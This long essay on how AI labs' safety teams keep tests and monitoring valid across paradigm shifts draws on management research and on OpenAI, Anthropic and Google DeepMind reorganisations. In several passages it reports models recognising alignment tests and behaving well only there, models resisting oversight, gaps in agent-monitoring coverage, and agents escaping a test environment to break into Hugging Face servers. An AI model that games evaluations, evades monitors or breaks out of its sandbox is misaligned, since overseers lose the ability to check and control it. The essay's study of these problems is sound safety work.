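Noticing a shift achieves little if the safety team, like Polaroid's digital group, can't act on what it knows. The team needs the authority to use some staff time and computing power for tests that were not in the annual plan, and to access the model and the product's tools without the product team's consent. How much of that authority it keeps near a launch will depend partly on who it reports to.

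To help tell whether a lack of authority or a lack of skill is slowing a safety team, a lab could record three dates for each new test: when someone on the team first raised the need, when the lab approved the work, and when the first usable result arrived. If someone raises the need on 1 March, gets approval on 1 August and has a result on 1 September, the delay is mostly due to a lack of authority. If approval comes on 8 March and the result still takes until September, the team probably lacks skills or equipment. The dates aren't conclusive, since a slow approval can also mean that the team made a weak case, but they distinguish these causes much better than a budget figure does.

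Some evidence suggests that action is often the bottleneck. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Sensing was therefore probably not the main problem in those incidents. They also argue that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

### Reconfiguring: old tests and new coverage

Teams find it easier to add tests than to retire them. An old test has a record of past scores and people who know how to run it. It may also give reassuring results, which makes it popular before a release. But a test can become less valid while its scores improve, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

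In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), published in METR's research *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models could increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that can distinguish them can behave well in the alignment tests and still do its best in the capability tests.

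Before discarding any of its 19 alignment tests, a team could find out which clues reveal that each one is a test, and repair those where the clue is just a clumsy detail, such as an implausible company name. It could run a replacement alongside the old test for two or three models to compare their scores. After that, keeping the old test in release reports would do more harm than good if readers were still reassured by a low score.

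Too much reconfiguring leads to the failure trap. One solution is to leave the tests alone most of the time and make a few people responsible for checking whether the tests still fit the product. Those people need some distance from the tests, or they may share the assumptions they are supposed to check.

Monitoring has to follow the work as it moves to new places. METR found in 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover RL runs when METR's testing began. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors every RL run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the outside check, because METR's exercise assessed the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and left out changes that OpenAI already had in progress (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*,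 2026). The exercise does show what such a check requires. Over three weeks, two outsiders had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff, and one of their main aims was to estimate what share of the agents' activity the monitors covered.

A coverage figure like that is a good measure of reconfiguring because it can fall even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose monitors cover all of a lab's 1,000 daily agent sessions, and a new research project adds another 3,000 on a separate system that they don't cover. Coverage drops from 100% to 25%, though every monitor works as well as before.

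### How quickly did the labs' frameworks change?

The dates of the labs' published safety frameworks allow a rough test of these ideas. Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, OpenAI its first *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind its first *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. All three came before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and they tied new tests partly to growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better training methods.

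| Company | What called for new tests in the first version | First revision after o1 | Most relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | October 2024 (1 month) | Interval lengthened to six months; thresholds for automating AI research |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold rise, or three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025 (5 months) | Thresholds for deceptive models, with monitoring of the chain of thought |
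| OpenAI | A twofold rise, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025 (7 months) | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and sandbagging under study |

The second half of each rule mattered. If a lab had judged effective compute by pretraining loss, the figure would hardly have changed between GPT-4o and o3. A calendar rule is useful because it works even when nobody has noticed a shift. Anthropic weakened its calendar rule by lengthening the interval from three months to six, just as shifts began to come faster. OpenAI's rule about breakthroughs covered reasoning models in principle, but it applied only if someone recognised the breakthrough as major.

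Google DeepMind's revision has the clearest connection to reasoning models. In it, the company proposed having automated monitors read a model's written reasoning, and recognised that this would stop being enough once models could reason in ways that people can't follow. The company had thus written down the assumption behind its safeguard while the safeguard still worked, 22 months before AISI reported that many of the properties such oversight depends on were weakening.

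The first versions from all three companies covered a model's ability to act autonomously, well before agents became the main product. But they mostly treated autonomy as an ability that a model might reach, and set a threshold for it. Later problems have come as much from tools, permissions, memory and the behaviour of groups of agents, which a threshold for one model doesn't capture. OpenAI's 2025 revision split its autonomy category and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research subjects, which don't trigger safeguards by themselves. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025, a year after o1.

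The delays in the table are weak evidence of how fast the teams adapted. Anthropic is very unlikely to have written its October revision in the month after o1, so that short gap is probably a coincidence. Tests can also change before the documents do. Apollo Research tested o1 for scheming before its release, seven months before OpenAI updated its framework to match. And a lab can revise its framework without changing any tests. A better record would list each test the lab added or retired, with the date and the reason.

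### Singapore, 2025 and 2026

Researchers inside and outside the labs have revised their shared priorities at about the same pace. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The next meeting, in May 2026, had participants from 13 countries and led to the 2026 edition that July.

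The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. Casper and Mindermann kept these three headings and added a fourth, societal resilience, which covers preparing society for AI misuse and failures. They added it because incidents had grown despite efforts at prevention, so the change came more from experience of harm than from any new kind of model.

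The technical updates are closer to a safety team's concerns. The 2026 edition treats models that resist oversight as a priority and describes their behaviour as a major practical challenge to safety testing. It also raises a problem with the labs' response. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. The edition recommends that test reports describe the whole configuration, since a result may depend on the tools and memory the model had. This recommendation concerns the links between parts, which Henderson and Clark also emphasised.

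A companion report on agents appeared in July 2026, after companies had spent a year rapidly deploying them. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. If a new shift arrives about once a year and experts revise their priorities about once a year, the current edition will be six months old on average when a shift arrives, before anyone has built a test from it.

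## Ambidexterity: dividing effort between current and future systems

A safety team can have tests for the next kind of system ready sooner if some of its staff start on them while the others test the current one. The team then has to divide its people and computing power between the two jobs. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes this as a choice between exploitation, or refining what already works, and exploration, or searching for something new. For a safety team, making a jailbreak test cheaper and more reliable is exploitation, while working out how to test a system that keeps learning after release is exploration.

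March thought organisations need both exploration and exploitation, since exploring alone can lead to a failure trap and exploiting alone to a competency trap. He also pointed out that organisations often choose how to divide their effort without noticing, through their targets and incentives. A lab makes this choice explicitly when it assigns four people to future systems, but it may not realise that it is also making the choice when it promotes people for finishing release tests on time.

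### Three ways to do both

Researchers call an organisation ambidextrous if it can both exploit and explore well. In structural ambidexterity, a company sets up a separate unit for exploration, with its own staff, procedures and culture, but the same senior executives oversee both this unit and the main business. Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly made the best-known case for this design in 1996.

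*USA Today* shows why separate units need a link at senior level. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) describes how its publisher, Tom Curley, set up an online news service in 1995 on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. Other executives saw it as a competitor and gave it little help. It ran short of cash and began losing talented people. The head of the service wanted to split it off entirely. Curley instead decided that it needed closer ties to the paper. He kept the units separate, but from 2000 he had their heads meet every day and tied executives' bonuses to growth across print, online and television.

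Contextual ambidexterity lets individuals decide how to divide their own time. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* describes an operations manager at a coffee and tea distributor in France who ran operations four days a week and spent the fifth developing a device that reported impending faults in vending machines. Several other countries later adopted the device. A safety team could give each tester a similar fifth day, but testers would probably lose it whenever a launch was close. Even researchers who favour this approach accept that routine work tends to crowd out exploration when the same people do both.

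Alternation means that the whole organisation explores for a while and then goes back to exploitation. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it paused access to its long-running model, built new tests and then restored access. Alternation works less well if shifts come quickly. If a team needs nine months to build tests for each shift, and a shift comes every 12 months, it has only three months a year for everything else.

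### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

O'Reilly and Tushman compared 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services, by 15 business units in nine industries.

| How the company organised the project | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Within the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team, outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit without support from the main business | 4 | None |
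| Separate unit joined to the business at senior level | 15 | More than 90% |

The difference is too large to be luck, but it may not all come from the structure. Companies with better managers may be more likely to choose the ambidextrous design and more likely to succeed with any design. The measure of success was also fairly loose, since a project could count if the company made practical use of what it had learned.

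Projects that changed structure partway through help with the first problem, because they allow comparisons within the same company. Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous design, and seven of them improved substantially. Three moved away from it, and two of those got substantially worse. But companies tend to reorganise projects that are doing badly, and some of these would have recovered anyway. Companies also make other changes when they reorganise. Curley replaced the head of the online unit and dismissed several senior executives who did not share his strategy, so it is hard to tell how much the new structure contributed.

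The one exception was when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one. In those cases, ordinary departments did as well as separate units. Much of safety teams' new work also replaces old work, so a better jailbreak test for next year's chat model, for example, may not need a separate unit. The case for separation is stronger for a test of a system that learns from its users, because no close equivalent exists today.

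### What surveys of managers can show

Most larger studies of ambidexterity rely on surveys. *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2002) used answers from 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. The survey asked whether management systems worked coherently towards the unit's goals (alignment) and whether they let the unit respond quickly to change (adaptability). Four more questions measured performance, including whether the organisation was achieving its full potential.

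Units that did well on both alignment and adaptability also had the best performance ratings. The five most ambidextrous units averaged 4.60 out of 7, compared with 4.10 for 18 moderately ambidextrous ones. But the same managers had rated both ambidexterity and performance, and people who are happy with their employer may give high marks for everything. When Gibson and Birkinshaw used junior staff's ratings of alignment and adaptability instead, the top two groups had almost the same performance scores, 4.13 and 4.11. Both still did better than the units that were mainly adaptable (3.88) or mainly aligned (3.41).

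So surveys of managers can detect real differences between organisations, especially when different people rate the cause and the effect. Gibson and Birkinshaw also found a correlation of 0.75 between employees' ratings of their company and its financial results relative to its peers, but in only ten companies. As with the studies of dynamic capabilities, it is unclear whether the ambidexterity or the success came first. A survey also can't reveal a problem that nobody in the organisation has noticed. Anthropic's testers, if asked before anyone looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, might sincerely have rated its alignment tests highly.

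Outside observers can misjudge the balance too. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article used Nokia as an example of balance because the company was trying many new mobile technologies while investing in its handsets. Nokia lost the smartphone market a few years later.

### The average effect is small or uncertain

The benefit of ambidexterity looks modest when researchers combine many studies. *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity* (Kerry and DeSimone, 2019) reports that a 2013 meta-analysis by Junni and colleagues found a corrected correlation of only 0.06 between ambidexterity and performance. If both follow a bell curve, the more ambidextrous firm would perform better in about 52% of randomly chosen pairs. The effect may be larger in some settings, since Junni and colleagues found that it depended heavily on the industry and on how researchers measured it. It was stronger when performance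 was measured by people's opinions.

Kerry and DeSimone blame part of the weak result on poor measures of ambidexterity. Some studies subtract a firm's exploitation score from its exploration score and treat a small difference as balance, so a firm that scores 1 on both rates the same as one that scores 7 on both. Others multiply the scores, so a firm with 5 and 2 rates the same as one with 2 and 5. Kerry and DeSimone reanalysed 50 studies and found that what exploration and exploitation had in common explained more of the variation in performance than either explained alone.

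Other reviews are less encouraging. Mathias (2014), in *Exploration, Exploitation, Ambidexterity, and Firm Performance*, combined 117 studies and found that ambidexterity had weaker effects than a focus on either exploration or exploitation. Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues (2025), in *Ambidexterity and innovation*, drew on 330 studies and questioned whether ambidexterity directly affects performance. A lab therefore has little reason to expect large gains from ambidexterity alone. It still has to do some exploration if it wants tests for new systems, so the more useful question is how to organise that exploration.

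The evidence partly favours separate units. Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019), in *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations. They found that structural separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, and helped more in high-technology settings, but that service firms did better without it. A safety team works in a high-technology company but provides something like a service to the rest of it, so it is unclear which result applies.

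Fourné and colleagues measured balance, not performance. Mathias, Mckenny and Crook (2018), in *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, looked at performance in 52 studies. They found stronger effects in firms that balanced exploration and exploitation simultaneously throughout the organisation than in firms that did so at different times or in different places. This counts against both alternating between the two and assigning them to separate units. The link between balance and performance was also weaker for long-term performance, which fits poorly with a theory about long-term survival.

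The two findings can both be true if a separate unit protects exploration but makes its results harder for everyone else to use. For a safety team, protecting exploration may be the more urgent problem, because release deadlines take priority over work with no deadline. The team would then need another way to get the results used, such as having the explorers help run the first real tests based on their work.

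### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the closest thing to a trial of structural separation in AI safety. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the team a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI argued that RLHF would eventually fail because people could not reliably judge the work of such systems. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human ability, then scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect the misalignment.

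Other staff remained responsible for the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so exploration and exploitation were clearly divided. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), most of OpenAI's previous alignment team moved to the new one. Jan Leike led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, chief scientist and board member. On paper, this was close to O'Reilly and Tushman's design, since the unit was separate and had a strong link to senior leadership.

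OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team never got anything close to this. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had to rely on a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra compute between those reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2%.

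The promise was vague enough to be hard to break. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team 1–2% in the first year and still kept its promise. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew fivefold, 20% of the old total would be 4% of the new one. A promise of a fixed number of chip-hours per quarter would have been much easier to check.

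The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper that described experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. But one source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever played no further part in directing the team. He and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months after announcing it. Goldman (2024) reported that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

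### Did the design fail, or did OpenAI never carry it out?

OpenAI mostly did not carry out the design. In one of O'Reilly and Tushman's success stories, Glenn Bradley, president of the contact-lens maker Ciba Vision, cancelled dozens of small projects on ordinary lenses to pay for six ambitious ones. He had the leaders of all six report to one executive with close ties across the company. Superalignment did not get the resources it was promised, and for its last six months it had no effective link to senior leadership. By then it looked more like *USA Today*'s online service before the reorganisation than like Ciba Vision's six projects. The team had less than a quarter of its planned time, so we can infer little from its record about whether its research plan would have worked.

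How much the design is to blame depends on when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble with computing power got worse after November 2023, and sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. That suggests the design depended too much on one person. But another source said the problems had existed from the beginning. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder on the board, could not get the team what OpenAI had promised, and a better-connected leader would not have been enough.

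Either way, the team's immediate problem was that it lacked power within the lab. It might also have lacked the knowledge to align superintelligence, as everyone did, but it was supposed to spend four years finding out how. A separate unit is especially likely to lack power if it has to ask for resources every quarter and its main benefit is years away. A lab could reduce this risk by giving the unit control of its computing power for a year at a time and publishing how much the unit used.

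The opposing view is that future-oriented researchers do better work when they are close to current models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by calling for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more emphasis on models under development and less on theories about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, suggested that the merger could help but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. OpenAI has since put safety and research under one leader again, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Closer contact with current models would probably give the researchers better evidence, but it would also subject them to the same deadlines as everyone else.

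### When might the next paradigm come?

How much effort a team should put into exploration depends partly on how soon it will need the results. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates a 25% chance of an advance as large as language models within three years. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Transformer-based language models were nine years old when he wrote in 2026, so he expects about nine more years before an equally large advance.

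His 25% figure fits a common mathematical version of the rule. If the last advance came T years ago, the chance of another within the next t years is

t ÷ (T + t).

With T = 9 and t = 3, this gives 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, reaches about 25% after five years.

Alexander thinks the next advance may come sooner than this because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems can increasingly contribute. He also expects labs to adopt a new paradigm quickly, since they already have the computing power to scale it up. But he thinks they have little reason to gamble on one while making language models bigger still works.

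The estimate is rough and depends heavily on which past advance a team starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes reasoning models in 2024. Starting there, T is 2 and the chance of another advance of that size within three years is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Reasoning models were a smaller change than language models, but they still forced safety teams to rethink their tests, so a team should expect its tests to go out of date sooner than the 25% figure suggests.

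### Four people for three years

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to have four people explore tests for an advance as large as language models. Without them, the lab would need 18 months after the advance to build valid tests. If they had prepared for three years, it would need nine months. The staffing and time figures are invented, and only the 25% comes from Alexander.

The group takes 4 × 3 = 12 person-years away from current safety work. It has a 25% chance of shortening the period without valid tests for the new system by nine months, so the expected saving is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 months. The group is worth having if a month without valid tests does more harm than losing 12 ÷ 2.25, or about 5.3, person-years of current work. A safety team of 40 does about 3.3 person-years of work in a month, so for a team that size the threshold equals about 1.6 months of the whole team's current work.

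Such a high bar may be reasonable, because current work on an older kind of system may matter much less once a far more capable one is in use. The bar also depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected saving | Break-even cost of a month without valid tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 months | 5.3 person-years |
| Chance of the advance is 60% | 5.4 months | 2.2 person-years |
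| Chance of the advance is 10% | 0.9 months | 13.3 person-years |
| Preparation saves only three months | 0.75 months | 16 person-years |
| Half the group's work also helps with current systems | 2.25 months | 2.7 person-years |

The case for the group is weakest if preparation saves little time. That could easily happen, because nobody knows what the new system will look like. The group could make its preparation more likely to save time by working on things that would be useful for most new systems, such as a way to check whether a test score still predicts behaviour.

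The simple calculation also assumes that the group will finish preparing before the advance arrives. By the formula above, the chance of arrival is 10% in the first year, about 8% in the second and about 7% in the third. If the time saved grows steadily from nothing to nine months over the three years, the expected saving falls to about one month, and the break-even cost rises to nearly 12 person-years. But there is a further 15% chance that the advance arrives in the three years after that. If the group's findings were still fully useful then, they would add 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 months and bring the break-even cost back down to about 5 person-years. Findings probably lose some value with age, so the true figure lies between the two.

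Even if four people are worth hiring, hiring only one might be better. Suppose that one person working for three years would save five months, and three more people would save only four more. The first person's 3 person-years of work would save an expected 1.25 months, or 2.4 person-years per month saved. The other three would work 9 person-years to save one more expected month. If avoiding a month without valid tests is worth 6 person-years, the group of four is worth hiring as a whole, at about 5.3 person-years per month saved, but the lab should hire only the first person because the other three would take 9.

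March's point about the wider society supports the opposite conclusion. If two other labs could use the same tests and would benefit equally, the break-even point per lab would fall from 5.3 to about 1.8 person-years. A lab that counted only its own benefit might then reject a group that was worth having for the three labs combined. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share Superalignment's results broadly, and such sharing is a good reason for labs to split the cost of the work.

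This assumes that the lab would act on the test results. If it changed its decisions only half as often as the results called for, valid tests would be worth about half as much, and the break-even point would double to 10.7 person-years. A safety team in that position may gain more from a firmer role in release decisions than from assigning four people to prepare for the next paradigm.

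## Whether safety should sit inside model development

A safety team's influence on release decisions depends partly on where it sits in the company. People who debate this often confuse closeness with independence. A team is close to development if it sees new systems early and works with the people who build them. It is independent if it has a separate reporting line and enough standing to delay a release. A team can be both, like a bank examiner who works in a bank's offices but answers to the regulator.

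Safety testers benefit more from working closely with model developers during a paradigm shift, because the old tests may not detect the change. Developers may not mention a change that is minor for them, so testers have to be close enough to the work to learn of it and ask how it affects the tests.

Independence also matters more after a shift because the evidence is weaker. A bad score on a test with a long record largely settles whether the company needs new safeguards, but a new test has no such record, and the safety team may have little more than a plausible worry. The company then has to decide who bears the burden of proof. An executive who is also responsible for the launch date can sincerely find the worry unconvincing, while a safety team with independent authority can ask the builders to show that the model is safe enough.

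### OpenAI's reorganisations after Superalignment

OpenAI closed two more groups after it disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment lasted 16 months, until February 2026, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" before leaving the company. Neither group ran the tests that releases depend on, so closing them probably had little direct effect on what OpenAI tested.

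OpenAI went further in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had included evaluations for dangerous capabilities, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

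The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about what happened next to the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

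In both accounts, separate senior people are responsible for separate dangers. The accounts differ on whether a team still connects those people, which matters for dangers that fall under more than one of them, such as an agent that uses hacking to get biological data. OpenAI's denial also doesn't settle whether the people who assess catastrophic risks are independent. If Jain reports to Glaese, as the July memo implies, those people answer to someone who also runs research, whether or not they form a team.

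OpenAI does have bodies higher up that are more independent, including the four-person board panel that can halt a release. But the panel depends on staff to tell it about dangers, so its independence helps little if staff are afraid to report them.

### The August slowdown and the October dismissals

OpenAI decided to slow down work on Astra about a week after the date the Financial Times gave for the end of the Preparedness team. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued to test the model.

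The wording is encouraging because it puts the burden of proof on the builders, with OpenAI pausing when it could not show that the danger was absent. The pause also came only days after the results, which is some evidence for integration. But only weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, carrying on as usual would have hurt any company. OpenAI has not said who decided to pause.

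OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang two months later, around the start of October, is stronger evidence of the safety staff's standing. Korbak and Balesni, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

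According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. The three researchers deny wrongdoing and give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company objected to her opening an executive's email, but that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

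Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It would help to know whether the company had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety the same way. The three wrote in an open letter that the abrupt firings were making former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds, because staff who don't know which rule was broken can't tell how to follow it. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's access. METR did publish its critical test of OpenAI's internal monitoring two weeks later, though it had done that work before the firings.

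### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind place safety work

Anthropic also keeps its safety researchers close to its models, and gets some independence by separating the people who write a risk assessment from the people who check it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was very low. Two other employees, from the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, reviewed the argument, and METR reviewed it from outside (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). The internal reviewers still worked for the company whose models they were judging. The officer responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy has also been someone who builds models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the job in October 2024.

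Keeping safety work close to model development did not prevent a long lapse in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, which Anthropic itself disclosed. The filters existed and the company took the danger seriously, so neither outdated skills nor a lack of authority obviously explains the lapse. It seems more likely that Anthropic failed to check where the filters were running.

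Google DeepMind's main safety team belongs to the research lab and works directly on Gemini. Review is partly separate from that work. In April 2025 the company described an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, which reviews projects. These councils are further from day-to-day development than the researchers, but their leaders are also company executives.

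None of the three labs has a safety organisation fully separate from the people who build or sell its models. The labs differ more in how they check safety work than in where it sits in the organisation, so comparing them can't show whether separation would be better.

### Premises of the two arguments

Chen argues for integration on the grounds that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case for the Preparedness changes, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He said more advanced technology needed stronger safeguards, and that the new structure would integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply.

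This argument holds only if the decisions that matter most for safety come early, before there is a finished model to test. That is increasingly true, because training choices affect whether a model's chain of thought remains readable, and agents can do damage inside a company before any public release.

It also assumes that people inside research learn about such decisions sooner. This is very plausible, though a separate team could get the same information if it had a right to see training plans.

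The weak point in Chen's argument is the unstated assumption that early involvement leads to influence when safety and speed conflict. Someone can attend every planning meeting and still lose every argument. Integration could even make those losses harder to see, because a disagreement inside one department leaves less of a record than a formal objection from another.

Critics of the July changes argue that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and is therefore less able to delay or block a product. Leike, who formerly led the Superalignment team, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He had left for a competitor, but he had seen OpenAI's decisions from inside.

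Their argument assumes that a safety team will sometimes need to ask for something the builders don't want, as happened in the Astra pause. It also assumes that a leader responsible for both research and safety will tend to undervalue such requests. Whether that is true depends on the leader and on what the company rewards. A vice-president whose bonus depends on launch dates has different incentives from one who would lose the job after a serious incident.

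Finally, the critics assume that a separate team would know enough to object at the right time. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people who don't work closely with the models file warnings that are then forgotten. Making the team independent doesn't fix that problem and could make it worse after a paradigm shift.

### Chief risk officers at American banks

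Banks offer a larger sample than AI labs. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) between 1995 and 2010. Companies scored higher if they had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among the five best paid, and had high pay relative to the chief executive. They also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and had independent directors with banking experience.

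Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as a company's average share price fall on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Companies that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next. Ellul and Yerramilli also found this pattern when they compared each company with itself at different times.

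This supports the case for independence, especially because many banks' usual risk measures failed during the crisis. A risk officer's authority may help even when their knowledge is poor, since a powerful officer can insist on a smaller position without being able to predict exactly how it will go wrong.

A bank's leaders may also have given the risk officer more power because they had already decided to be cautious. Comparing a bank with itself over time accounts for traits that never change, such as its home state, but not for a change in how cautious its leaders are. A lab that copied the job title without having cautious leaders might get little benefit.

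The index measures the standing of a bank's risk staff much better than it measures their distance from the traders. A chief risk officer can be one of the five best-paid people in the bank while the risk staff sit beside the traders. So the study gives a reason to care about the rank and pay of whoever speaks for safety researchers, and about whether the directors above that person understand the business, but no reason to move the researchers away from the builders. Standing has limits, because risk controllers may not recognise the danger in the first place, as seems to have happened at UBS.

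### What the Columbia board found at NASA

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned, and all seven astronauts died. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

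Foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures. None of those shuttles had been lost to it, so managers saw foam as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the wing. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra.

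NASA's safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but they said little. The shuttle programme paid for their work, and they could not do their own detailed analyses. NASA's headquarters safety office had no direct authority over them. Their case counts strongly against the assumption that attending meetings gives safety staff influence.

Engineers also used a method outside its range when they estimated the damage with Crater, a program based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. Engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage, but they had only seen it do so with much smaller pieces. NASA's trouble was therefore partly a lack of valid knowledge. More authority would not have made Crater reliable, but it could have secured the pictures,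 which would have been better evidence than any calculation.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA headquarters take direct control of the shuttle's safety organisation and fund it independently. It also recommended a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to set technical requirements and decide on exceptions. That authority would have had to understand the shuttle in detail. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a group with its own computing power and full access to the models, whose members' pay didn't depend on the launch.

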